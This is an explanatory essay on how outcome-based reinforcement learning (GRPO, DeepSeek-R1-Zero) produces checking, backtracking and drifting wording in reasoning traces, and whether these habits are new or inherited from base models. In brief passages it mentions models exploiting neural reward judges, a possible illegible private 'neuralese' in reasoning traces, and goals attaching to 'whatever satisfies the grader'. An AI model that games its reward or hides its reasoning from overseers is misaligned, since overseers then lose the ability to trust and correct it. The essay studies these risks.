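# Emergent reasoning behaviours and drifting reasoning language in models trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning

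## What does outcome-based reinforcement learning reward, and what would count as a new concept?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of these models to work through a problem in writing before answering it, and one common training method grades only the answer. Models trained this way have come to check their own results, abandon one approach for another, switch between English and Chinese partway through their reasoning, and sometimes use words in ways that no ordinary reader would recognise. The training objective doesn't specify any of these habits. One explanation is that the reward formed new concepts inside the models, and the other is that it changed only how often and when the models use concepts they already had.

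### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives the opening of a document, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and has its parameters adjusted to raise the probability of the token that does come next. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at Anthropic, points out how much next-token prediction demands. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague wants his recommendation for a job he secretly wants himself, it needs some model of what each of them knows and wants. A base model therefore has many concepts before anyone trains it to be useful. It can even serve as a crude assistant if a developer puts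 a few sample conversations before the user's question, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation.

Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example texts, often a question with its reasoning and answer. SFT works the same way as pretraining but uses different texts. If people wrote the examples, human usage determines which words the training favours.

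Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates itself. The model writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) and then a final answer. The answer is rewarded if it is correct, and a parameter update makes well-rewarded output more likely. When a program checks the answers, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Most of the later discussion goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The reward had two parts of equal weight. An accuracy reward compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or ran code against test cases. A format reward went to answers that put their reasoning between two set markers. The format reward depended only on where the reasoning appeared, so sound algebra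 and gibberish would earn the same total reward if both sat between the markers and were followed by the same correct answer. DeepSeek-AI decided against using a second neural network to judge the output on reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit such judges in large training runs. It also skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model, and that unrestricted training would better encourage "the emergence of novel reasoning capabilities". That hypothesis is hard to assess without a definition of "novel".

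### One number for a whole answer

The algorithm behind the run is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of G answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and each answer i receives a reward r. GRPO then converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

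Take four answers to one question, of which only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one; they average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it averages. The advantages are then +1.5 and −0.5, which alters the scale and leaves the pattern alone.)

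A correct answer counts for more when few others in its group are correct. One correct answer among sixteen gets about +3.87, while each of fifteen correct answers gets only about +0.26. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no reward signal. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes, because a question it never answers correctly provides no push towards the right answer. Progress on easier questions may later bring such a question within reach.

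The advantage belongs to the answer as a whole. Since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens, and the update (at its first step, before any limits apply) takes this form:

$$A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(o_i \mid q) = A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, q is the question, o with subscript i is the answer, t numbers its tokens, and ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to increase what follows it. The same A multiplies every term. Suppose the correct answer in the example sets up an equation, makes a sign error, breaks off with "wait", fixes the error, repeats one line for no reason and then finishes. The sign error, the "wait", the fix and the repetition all get +1.73. A wrong answer may contain flawless algebra up to its last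 line, and every token of that algebra gets −0.58. Late in DeepSeek's run, an answer could be as long as 65,536 tokens, all sharing a single value of A.

Useful steps are reinforced more than useless ones only through averaging over many answers. If "wait" appears once in the correct answer and once in one of the wrong ones, its pushes add up to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. If it appears once in each of the four answers, they cancel. DeepSeek's settings (32 questions per step, sixteen answers to each, 10,400 steps) produce about 5.3 million answers, enough for a habit that regularly accompanies success to be reinforced more than one that does not. But a phrase that happens to occur alongside good reasoning gets the same credit as the reasoning, even if it contributes nothing, and a reward for correctness does not remove that credit unless the phrase starts to make correct answers less likely.

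Tokens that receive equal credit also don't change equally. When the model writes a token, the update to the raw score that the network gives it is proportional to one minus the token's probability. The score of a token with a probability of 0.01 therefore changes about ninety-nine times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.99 each time it is written, though it is written much less often. These effects allow for strange wording but don't predict it.

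### What the KL penalty holds in place

GRPO's objective contains two restraints. A clipping rule stops an answer from earning further credit once its probability has moved beyond a set ratio in a single round of updates. The restraint that bears on wording is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and for each answer the objective subtracts a small multiple β of

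$$\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where the numerator is the answer's probability under the reference model and the denominator its probability under the model in training. The expression is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. If the trained model gives an answer twice the probability that the reference does, the value is about 0.19; if it gives half, about 0.31. A model that began to write gibberish would pay for it, because the reference model finds gibberish improbable.

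The size of the penalty depends on β, for which *DeepSeek-R1* reports a value of 0.001. Differentiating the expression shows that the penalty's downward pull on an answer that training has made more likely never exceeds β. This is tiny compared with the +1.73 in the example, so the penalty hardly matters when the reward favours some answers over others. It matters more for a filler phrase whose advantages cancel out, because it is then the only consistent influence on the phrase's frequency and pulls it back towards its old level.

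However, DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. After the first replacement, the penalty compared the model with a recent version of itself instead of the base model, so any odd usage that had developed by then became part of the standard. A penalty of this kind slows the drift in a model's language but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

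### Four ways in which reward could change a model

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token of text it processes. A feature is a direction in those activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a speaker's hesitation. From here on, an internal concept means a feature, or a stable combination of features, that the model uses to represent something and that affects its behaviour. A direction that responds reliably to prime numbers is not a concept in this sense if no later computation depends on it. Researchers test for the effect by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Marks and colleagues cite a clear example from Templeton and colleagues (2024). Some features respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and adding them to an AI assistant's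 activations makes the assistant sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic.

With this definition one can separate four changes that look much alike to somebody who reads only the traces.

The least dramatic possibility is that the reward makes an old behaviour more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. For example, a base model might check its arithmetic in two answers out of a hundred, and the trained model in sixty. Researchers can show sharpening by sampling the base model many times on the same questions and finding the same behaviour, serving the same function, at a lower rate. Marks and colleagues describe a more general account, in which post-training mainly elicits abilities that the model already has. A base model can write good code but often writes mediocre code because that is often the more likely continuation, and post-training makes good code more likely.

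A model may also put an old representation to a new use. The best example comes from outside reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, and found a feature that strongly controlled this behaviour. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning changed the role of an existing representation in controlling the assistant's behaviour. In a reasoning model, the equivalent would be a direction that once represented a narrator's doubt and now triggers backtracking in algebra. Evidence for such a change would show that the direction responds to the same texts in the base and trained models, but that steering along it has an effect only in the trained model. If steering also makes the base model backtrack,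 the use already existed and only its frequency has changed.

Training may also combine old concepts into a new skill. In that case, the base model can perform each step separately but fails at the whole task however many attempts it gets, while the trained model succeeds. To show that the skill is built from old concepts, researchers would have to find the component features in both models and show that disabling any one of them breaks the skill. Whether post-training creates skills in this way is disputed, and Marks and colleagues cite one result on each side. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models, fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, appear to acquire the ability from scratch. Even the chess result wouldn't settle whether the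 models learned new concepts, because a model could get the same score by rearranging old knowledge about pieces and squares or by using new representations.

The remaining possibility is that the trained model has a representation the base model lacked, which is what people usually mean by a new concept. This claim requires the most evidence. Researchers must find a direction (or a stable combination of directions) in the trained model that responds to one recognisable thing, show by steering or removal that behaviour depends on it, and show that the base model has no counterpart. The last step requires running the base model on the trained model's own traces. Otherwise, a feature may seem to be missing only because the base model was never given text that would activate it.

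The line between a new skill and a new representation is blurry, because the definition lets a stable combination count as a concept. Multiplying two numbers and then checking the remainder is a procedure that uses two old concepts in succession. If the trained model came to compute the combination in one place, and later steps used it as a single item, the model would have a concept that the base model lacked, though one made from old material. Some findings will probably fall near this line, and for those it is more useful to report which parts are old and what the combination does than to argue over the label.

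It is also hard to show with present tools that a model has learned no new concepts. Researchers compare models using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features for two or more models, but both can miss things. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work well on its post-trained version, which suggests that most of the base model's concepts carry over. They caution, however, that features formed during post-training may be harder to interpret than inherited ones, in which case researchers would mostly find inherited features whatever the true proportion. Failing to find new concepts is therefore weaker evidence than finding a well-tested example.

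Reinforcement learning can, in principle, form new concepts. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random parameters learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning, without human games to copy. Those networks had no earlier concepts to reuse, but a language model has many, and Marks and colleagues expect training to tend to reuse them, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes. Reward also provides much less information for building concepts than pretraining does, with some 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts compared with a signal at every token of a vast body of text. It therefore seems reasonable to expect reuse by default and to ask for positive evidence of new concepts.

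### Why odd text cannot settle the matter

Strange wording does not by itself show that a model has a new concept, though public discussion tends to start there. The network forms an internal state and then converts that state into probabilities for the next token, and training can alter either stage. Suppose a model begins to write "lantern" wherever it used to write "check this". The internal state may be exactly what it was before, even though the word has no evident meaning to a reader and suggests an alien idea. A switch from English to Chinese in the middle of a proof may likewise leave the concept unchanged.

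The reverse case, a new concept expressed in ordinary words, is harder to notice. A model might form a representation of a family of problems that has no textbook name, and express it through "so", "by symmetry" or "let's try the other way". The trace would look ordinary, so readers would have little reason to investigate.

Text alone cannot establish even the most modest of the four changes. A model that writes "wait" more often may not be checking its work more often. Whether it is depends on what follows the word and whether the answer changes as a result. Whether the behaviour is old depends on how the base model behaves when sampled. Odd passages can help researchers decide where to look, but answering these questions requires sampling the base model, altering the trace in experiments, and measuring activations.

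Theory is little help in predicting how odd the text will become. Marks and colleagues consider whether models will develop "neuralese", a private language in the reasoning trace that helps with the task but that humans cannot read. They would expect the trace to stay legible if the model treats it as the thoughts of the assistant character it is portraying, but would have no such expectation if the model treats it only as a means of producing that portrayal. They do not know which is the case.

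### Concepts before goals

Whether reinforcement learning produces new concepts matters to an argument about AI safety. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a model must learn concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty during pretraining on human writing, before developers train it to pursue anything. Natural selection could not aim human motives directly at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), because until recently no human had the concept. Drives such as hunger evolved long before anyone could understand their purpose. In a language model, a trained goal can attach to a human concept the model already has, which Carlsmith thinks makes human-like motives more likely. Concepts formed during reinforcement learning would weaken this argument, because whatever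 earned reward would shape them while the model was acquiring its goals, and a goal might attach to one of them instead.

Carlsmith is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the book's argument depends on the premise that current methods will produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to bring high reward in training. Carlsmith concedes that a system can know what honesty means without caring about it, and that the human-like features researchers find inside models are partly a product of where they look. Carlsmith also admits to getting an impression of a "strange, alien mind" from reasoning traces published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, but considers their interpretation an open question.

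The amount of reinforcement learning also matters. Marks and colleagues expect the case for mere elicitation to weaken as post-training grows, since more training gives new behaviour more opportunity to form from scratch. Anthropic states that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and will probably keep growing. Judging intuitively, Marks and colleagues had not found that their account became any worse over that year at predicting how assistants behave. How much a new concept would weaken Carlsmith's argument depends on what the concept represents. A concept of a family of integrals would weaken it very little, but a concept of whatever satisfies the grader, formed under reward and available for a goal to attach to, would weaken it a great deal.

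## How did checking and backtracking appear in DeepSeek-R1-Zero?

DeepSeek started the run from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model had seen no examples chosen to teach it how to reason before reinforcement learning began.

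A base model may follow a bare question with more questions, so DeepSeek placed each training question in a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first reasons "in the mind" and then gives the answer, with a pair of markers around each part. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy because it wanted to see what developed without one. The template makes some deliberation likely, since it describes an assistant thinking before answering, but it includes no instruction to check the work.

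Training then ran for 10,400 steps on the accuracy and format rewards alone. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs.

### Higher scores and longer answers

DeepSeek followed the model's progress on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high school mathematics competition, and averaged the score over sixteen answers to each problem. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%.)

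The improvement varied with difficulty on MATH, a collection of problems that people have sorted into five levels. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. Small differences between levels mean little. Level 1, for example, has only 43 of the 500 test problems, so one or two failures move its score by several points.

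The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran both the base model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long, averaging 4,965 characters instead of 621 when correct and 8,206 instead of 1,039 when incorrect. DeepSeek's first preprint called the growth in length an intrinsic development that external adjustments did not cause. The revised version is less sweeping and attributes a jump in both length and score to the new length limit at step 8,200.

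### Reflective words and the "aha moment"

To measure reflection, DeepSeek counted words that signal it, using a list merged from three experts' suggestions: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. Most of the rise was gradual, but "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

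The best-known evidence is a single trace from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

Some lines later, the model interrupts its solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate the solution step by step and backtracks to the original equation, where it starts squaring again.

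The algebra up to the fourth-degree equation is correct, so the model has no error to fix in those lines. There is still good reason to be careful here, because squaring can add solutions that the original equation doesn't have. When a = 3, the fourth-degree equation has the roots 1, −2, about 2.30 and about −1.30. A square root cannot be negative, which rules out −2 and −1.30, and putting 2.30 into the left side of the original equation gives about 0.83. Only x = 1 works, so the correct sum is 1, and in general it is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The roots of the fourth-degree equation add up to zero for every a, because it has no x³ term, so a solver who summed them without testing them in the original equation would answer zero and earn no accuracy reward.

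DeepSeek's excerpt ends as the model begins its second round of squaring, before it tests the roots or gives a final answer. The excerpt therefore shows the model interrupting itself and starting again, but not that starting again corrected anything. The first preprint nonetheless presented the trace as a demonstration of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later reduced the anthropomorphic language in its descriptions in response to peer review.

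### What the word counts measure

Counting reflective words is only a rough way to measure reflection, because "but" and "however" can mark any contrast and "evaluate" is the ordinary mathematical term for working out a value. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" out of their own list because these often appeared where there was no reflection. Their narrower list could still flag text that wasn't reflection. For example, one solution planned to try values of k in turn and, if a value failed, to "increase k and check again", which describes a search through candidates rather than a reconsideration. They therefore counted a case only if a second language model, reading the whole answer, also judged it to contain reflection. They found reflection more often in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already reflected some of the time, so the increase doesn't seem to be purely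 an artefact of DeepSeek's word list.

The count of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, but answers also became eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per answer without adjusting for length, reflective words made up no larger a share of the text than before, and perhaps a slightly smaller one. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions, and it doesn't explain the rise of "wait", which started from almost nothing. An answer with seven real checks also contains more checking than an answer with one, whatever its length. But the five- to sevenfold rise can't show that the model devoted a growing share of its reasoning to reflection.

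More reflection doesn't necessarily mean better answers, either. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Checking may still help, because a model might reconsider mainly when an attempt is already going badly, which would put the reflective answers at a disadvantage from the start. Reflection could also have helped the model find new solutions during training, which a comparison of finished answers wouldn't detect.

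Most close readings of such traces concern a later model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on edited reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) labelled the stages of 400 DeepSeek-R1 traces. The model typically restates the problem, works out an interim answer, and then reconsiders that answer repeatedly. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches the correct answer, three, and then rechecks several times what "half that much" refers to, getting three each time. Marjanović and colleagues call such repetition "rumination".

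On harder problems, reconsidering can cast doubt on a correct answer. When asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three insist on sitting together, the model first gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes one person's seat and gets 240, repeatedly compares the two results, and later gets 480. However, these traces are poor evidence of what reward alone produces. Marjanović and colleagues warn that selected and corrected training examples may have strongly shaped the patterns, and DeepSeek attributes the vivid style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mainly to heuristics its engineers designed.

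### Did the new length limit bring out "wait"?

The spikes in "wait" came close to when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The two may be connected, though this is an inference from the timing and from how the reward works. DeepSeek credits the new limit with the jump in length and score, but explains the spikes as a stage in learning.

An answer that hits the token limit before it reaches a conclusion receives no accuracy reward. Under the old limit, a model that abandoned an approach after 25,000 tokens had fewer than 8,000 left to try another. Under the new limit, it had more than 40,000. Late restarts would have led to correct answers more often, and GRPO would have reinforced the words that introduced them. Longer answers would also have included "wait" more times, even if the model used it at a constant rate.

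However, "wait" had been appearing occasionally since about step 4,000, so the new limit can't explain why the model began using it. DeepSeek's description places the spikes only "after step 8000", so they may have begun before the change at step 8,200. A second run that kept the old limit would test the idea.

### The length bias in GRPO

Longer answers may also have a cause that has nothing to do with better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO, as its original description defines it, divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Leaving out the clipping rule and the KL penalty, the update is then

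$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i} \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

where L with subscript i is the number of tokens in answer i and the other symbols mean what they did before. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Each token of the short answer receives −0.58 / 500, or −0.00116. Each token of the long answer receives a tenth of that. The update therefore discourages every step of a long wrong answer less than every step of a short one. Among correct answers the effect runs the other way, and the tokens of short answers get the most encouragement. The combined pressure favours brief correct answers and long incorrect ones.

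A second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, and the software divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, instead of the length of each answer. They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each version of the algorithm on questions from MATH. Answers grew longer under both versions while rewards were rising. When the rewards levelled off, answers kept growing under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter incorrect answers and was no less accurate. Some of the growth in length therefore came from how GRPO calculates its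 updates, though some accompanied real improvement.

It is uncertain how far this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by answer length, but the code used in training may differ from it. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives, and found that all five divided by answer length although PPO's published objective does not. Several early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result used such code, so the growing length of their models' answers is weak evidence that long reasoning emerges by itself.

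### What later training runs found

One open training run suggests that reflective language can increase without this bias. In *SRPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek's template. They weighted all tokens equally instead of averaging within each answer, so division by length is unlikely to have caused the increase. The model showed little sign of checking early in training, but rechecking, hesitation and attempts at other methods gradually became more common. On some mathematics problems, it also wrote a short program to verify a result it had already worked out without code.

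The model's behaviour depended heavily on its training questions. When trained only on mathematics, it wrote steadily longer answers and began to re-examine its steps, and it carried this detailed reasoning over to programming tasks. Its answers stayed short when it was trained only on programming problems, and it often wrote code straight away with little analysis. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't lead to checking on every kind of task. A plausible reason is that written checking improves the chance of a correct answer more in a long calculation than in a short program.

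*SRPO* also relies on word patterns, counting the answers that contain at least one. This count rises as answers get longer, even if the listed words are no more frequent per sentence. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, about 18% of 20-sentence answers will contain one, compared with about 80% of 160-sentence answers.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) got a different result with a stricter measure in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. From versions saved throughout training, they collected more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They then used a judging model to identify traces that switched from one strategy to another, which is closer to backtracking than a word count is. These shifts appeared in about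 6.3% of traces and did not become more common with training. Traces that contained them were usually less accurate.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also defined an "aha moment" in a way that researchers can test. All earlier versions of the model must have failed at the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and in the current version the traces with a shift must be more accurate than its traces overall. Hardly any cases met these conditions.

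These findings don't rule out a real increase in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was far larger and trained for more than ten times as many steps. The longest of the smaller runs lasted 1,000 steps, and "wait" was still almost absent from DeepSeek's run well past that point. The small models also improved only modestly, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model going from 31% to 35% on mathematics. But the results do undermine the assumption that a change of direction in a trace is usually a successful correction. Prompted reconsideration did better in a study by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, where accuracy on mathematics rose by 8.41 percentage points when they cued a model to reconsider and answer again if its first answer had shown high uncertainty.

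## Were these behaviours already in the base model?

DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote some reflective passages before DeepSeek applied any reinforcement learning to it. Liu and colleagues tested it because earlier doubts about the "aha moment" came from studies of other base models. They gave it 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's template and sampled eight answers to each question at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of its eight answers did, according to both their word list and GPT-4o-mini, which read the answers. Each method makes mistakes that the other can catch. For example, GPT-4o-mini labelled as reflective an answer that only worked down the multiples of 4 until it reached one divisible by 3.

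Liu and colleagues describe the result as "a decent amount" of self-reflection. Counting the questions with at least one reflective answer makes a rare behaviour look more common. If 1% of answers contain reflection and each question gets eight answers, about 8% of questions will be counted. Not all the examples show self-correction. In one, the model writes "Aha!" when it finds a trigonometric identity it can use, but it isn't correcting a mistake. In another, about Pascal's triangle, the model breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking", starts again and gives the correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows, although it had received no reward for restarting.

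How often a small base model reflects depends heavily on the preceding text. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in about 0.6% of cases on 500 MATH problems. They then took reasoning traces from a version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, cut each trace just before a "wait", and let the base model continue. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the fine-tuned model. The base model can evidently recognise where a reflection might come. However, it also continues text in the style it is given, and a "wait" that suits the style may not begin a useful check.

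### Correcting errors partway through pretraining

Essential AI (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested for correction more directly. It examined 40 published checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, using six sets of tasks that covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. The model received either a worked solution with small planted errors that led to a wrong answer, or its own failed attempt. Both were followed by "Wait,", and the model had to continue to the correct answer.

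Six sets of tasks and 40 checkpoints make 240 combinations. The models recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of them, and from an error of their own at least once in 154. A single recovery is an easy threshold to meet, since the planted-error version of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, has 9,070 items. Essential AI also counted every correct answer as reflection, even if it never acknowledged an error. A model could therefore ignore the flawed working, solve the problem afresh and still be counted as reflecting.

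The trend over pretraining is better evidence. With planted errors, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76 across the tasks. Answers that both acknowledged the error and reached the correct answer also became more common, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. Progress was slower when the errors were the model's own. On GSM8K, the correlation with compute was 0.75 for acknowledging an error but only 0.26 for reaching the correct answer. This condition was harder partly because it used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

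Essential AI also varied the interruption on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Some runs had no interruption, some had "Wait,", and some had "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after a plain "Wait," closely fitted a mixture of the other two conditions:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1 - e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly acknowledged an error after "Wait,". The first accuracy on the right is for runs with such an acknowledgement. The second is for runs without the "Wait," interruption, and it counts only correct answers that contain no explicit acknowledgement. If e is 40% and the two accuracies are 60% and 20%, the formula gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. "Wait," helps to the extent that it leads the model to treat its earlier working as faulty, and more pretraining raised e.

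In this experiment, though, the researchers inserted "Wait," after reasoning they knew was wrong. A reasoning model has to produce the interruption itself, without being told whether there is an error. The OLMo-2 results show that pretraining alone can teach a model to repair flawed reasoning after an interruption, but they provide much less evidence of how often it would interrupt itself at the right moment.

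### Why Qwen improved at Countdown and Llama did not

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing habits, a base model that has them should benefit more from training than one that lacks them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

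They studied four habits, all of which could help with this puzzle. Backward chaining means working back from the target, for example by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4. Subgoal setting means choosing an intermediate goal, such as making 8 from the other three numbers. Verification means checking a result against the goal, such as finding that 30 − 25 − 3 gives 2, not 8. Backtracking means dropping that attempt and trying another combination.

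Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30. GPT-4o-mini classified the habits in the models' output. Before training, all four were much more common in Qwen. Its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, which remained rare in Llama.

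Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison could not show that the habits caused the improvement. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen combinations of the four habits, then briefly fine-tuned Llama on them before repeating the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after this training.

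In further runs, Llama models that learned from empty reasoning traces, or from traces that contained placeholder tokens and matched the length of the real examples, stayed at about 30–35%, so having more room to compute does not explain the improvement by itself. Learning correct solutions from the examples does not explain it either, because a model whose examples all displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers did as well as one that had learned from correct solutions.

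Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found something similar with supervised fine-tuning alone. Training on long reasoning traces with incorrect answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct traces, and removing reasoning keywords also had little effect. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy much more. The order of proposing, checking and revising seems to matter more than the keywords that mark those steps.

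In the Llama model that had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less common. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so it cannot reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks.

The experiment shows that adding the habits was enough to make this Llama model improve, but a model without them might still have acquired them by chance in a longer run. The habits also didn't have to come from pretraining. Llama learned them from another model's examples, and it was enough that they were present before reinforcement learning began.

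### Where the habits come from in human text

Gandhi and colleagues used a model to classify 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web text, and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. Most published mathematics leaves this work out, as when a textbook prints a successful proof without the failed attempts that came before it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) points to a similar gap in later training, where human examples and preferences strongly favour polished answers over ones that contain an error and its correction.

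Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, generated phrases typical of an "aha moment" and searched OpenWebMath for similar text. Many of the matches came from discussion forums, where several users proposed approaches, pointed out errors and backtracked. Yeo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning traces may derive from such dialogue, though they caution that forums supply much of OpenWebMath anyway. On this account, a base model learns to write an objection after a doubtful step because another person often replied with one in the training text, and in a reasoning trace the model writes both sides of the exchange as a single speaker.

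The wording of these behaviours is consistent with an origin in the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models often write "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tend to use phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which the DeepSeek models do not use. They attribute the difference to pretraining data.

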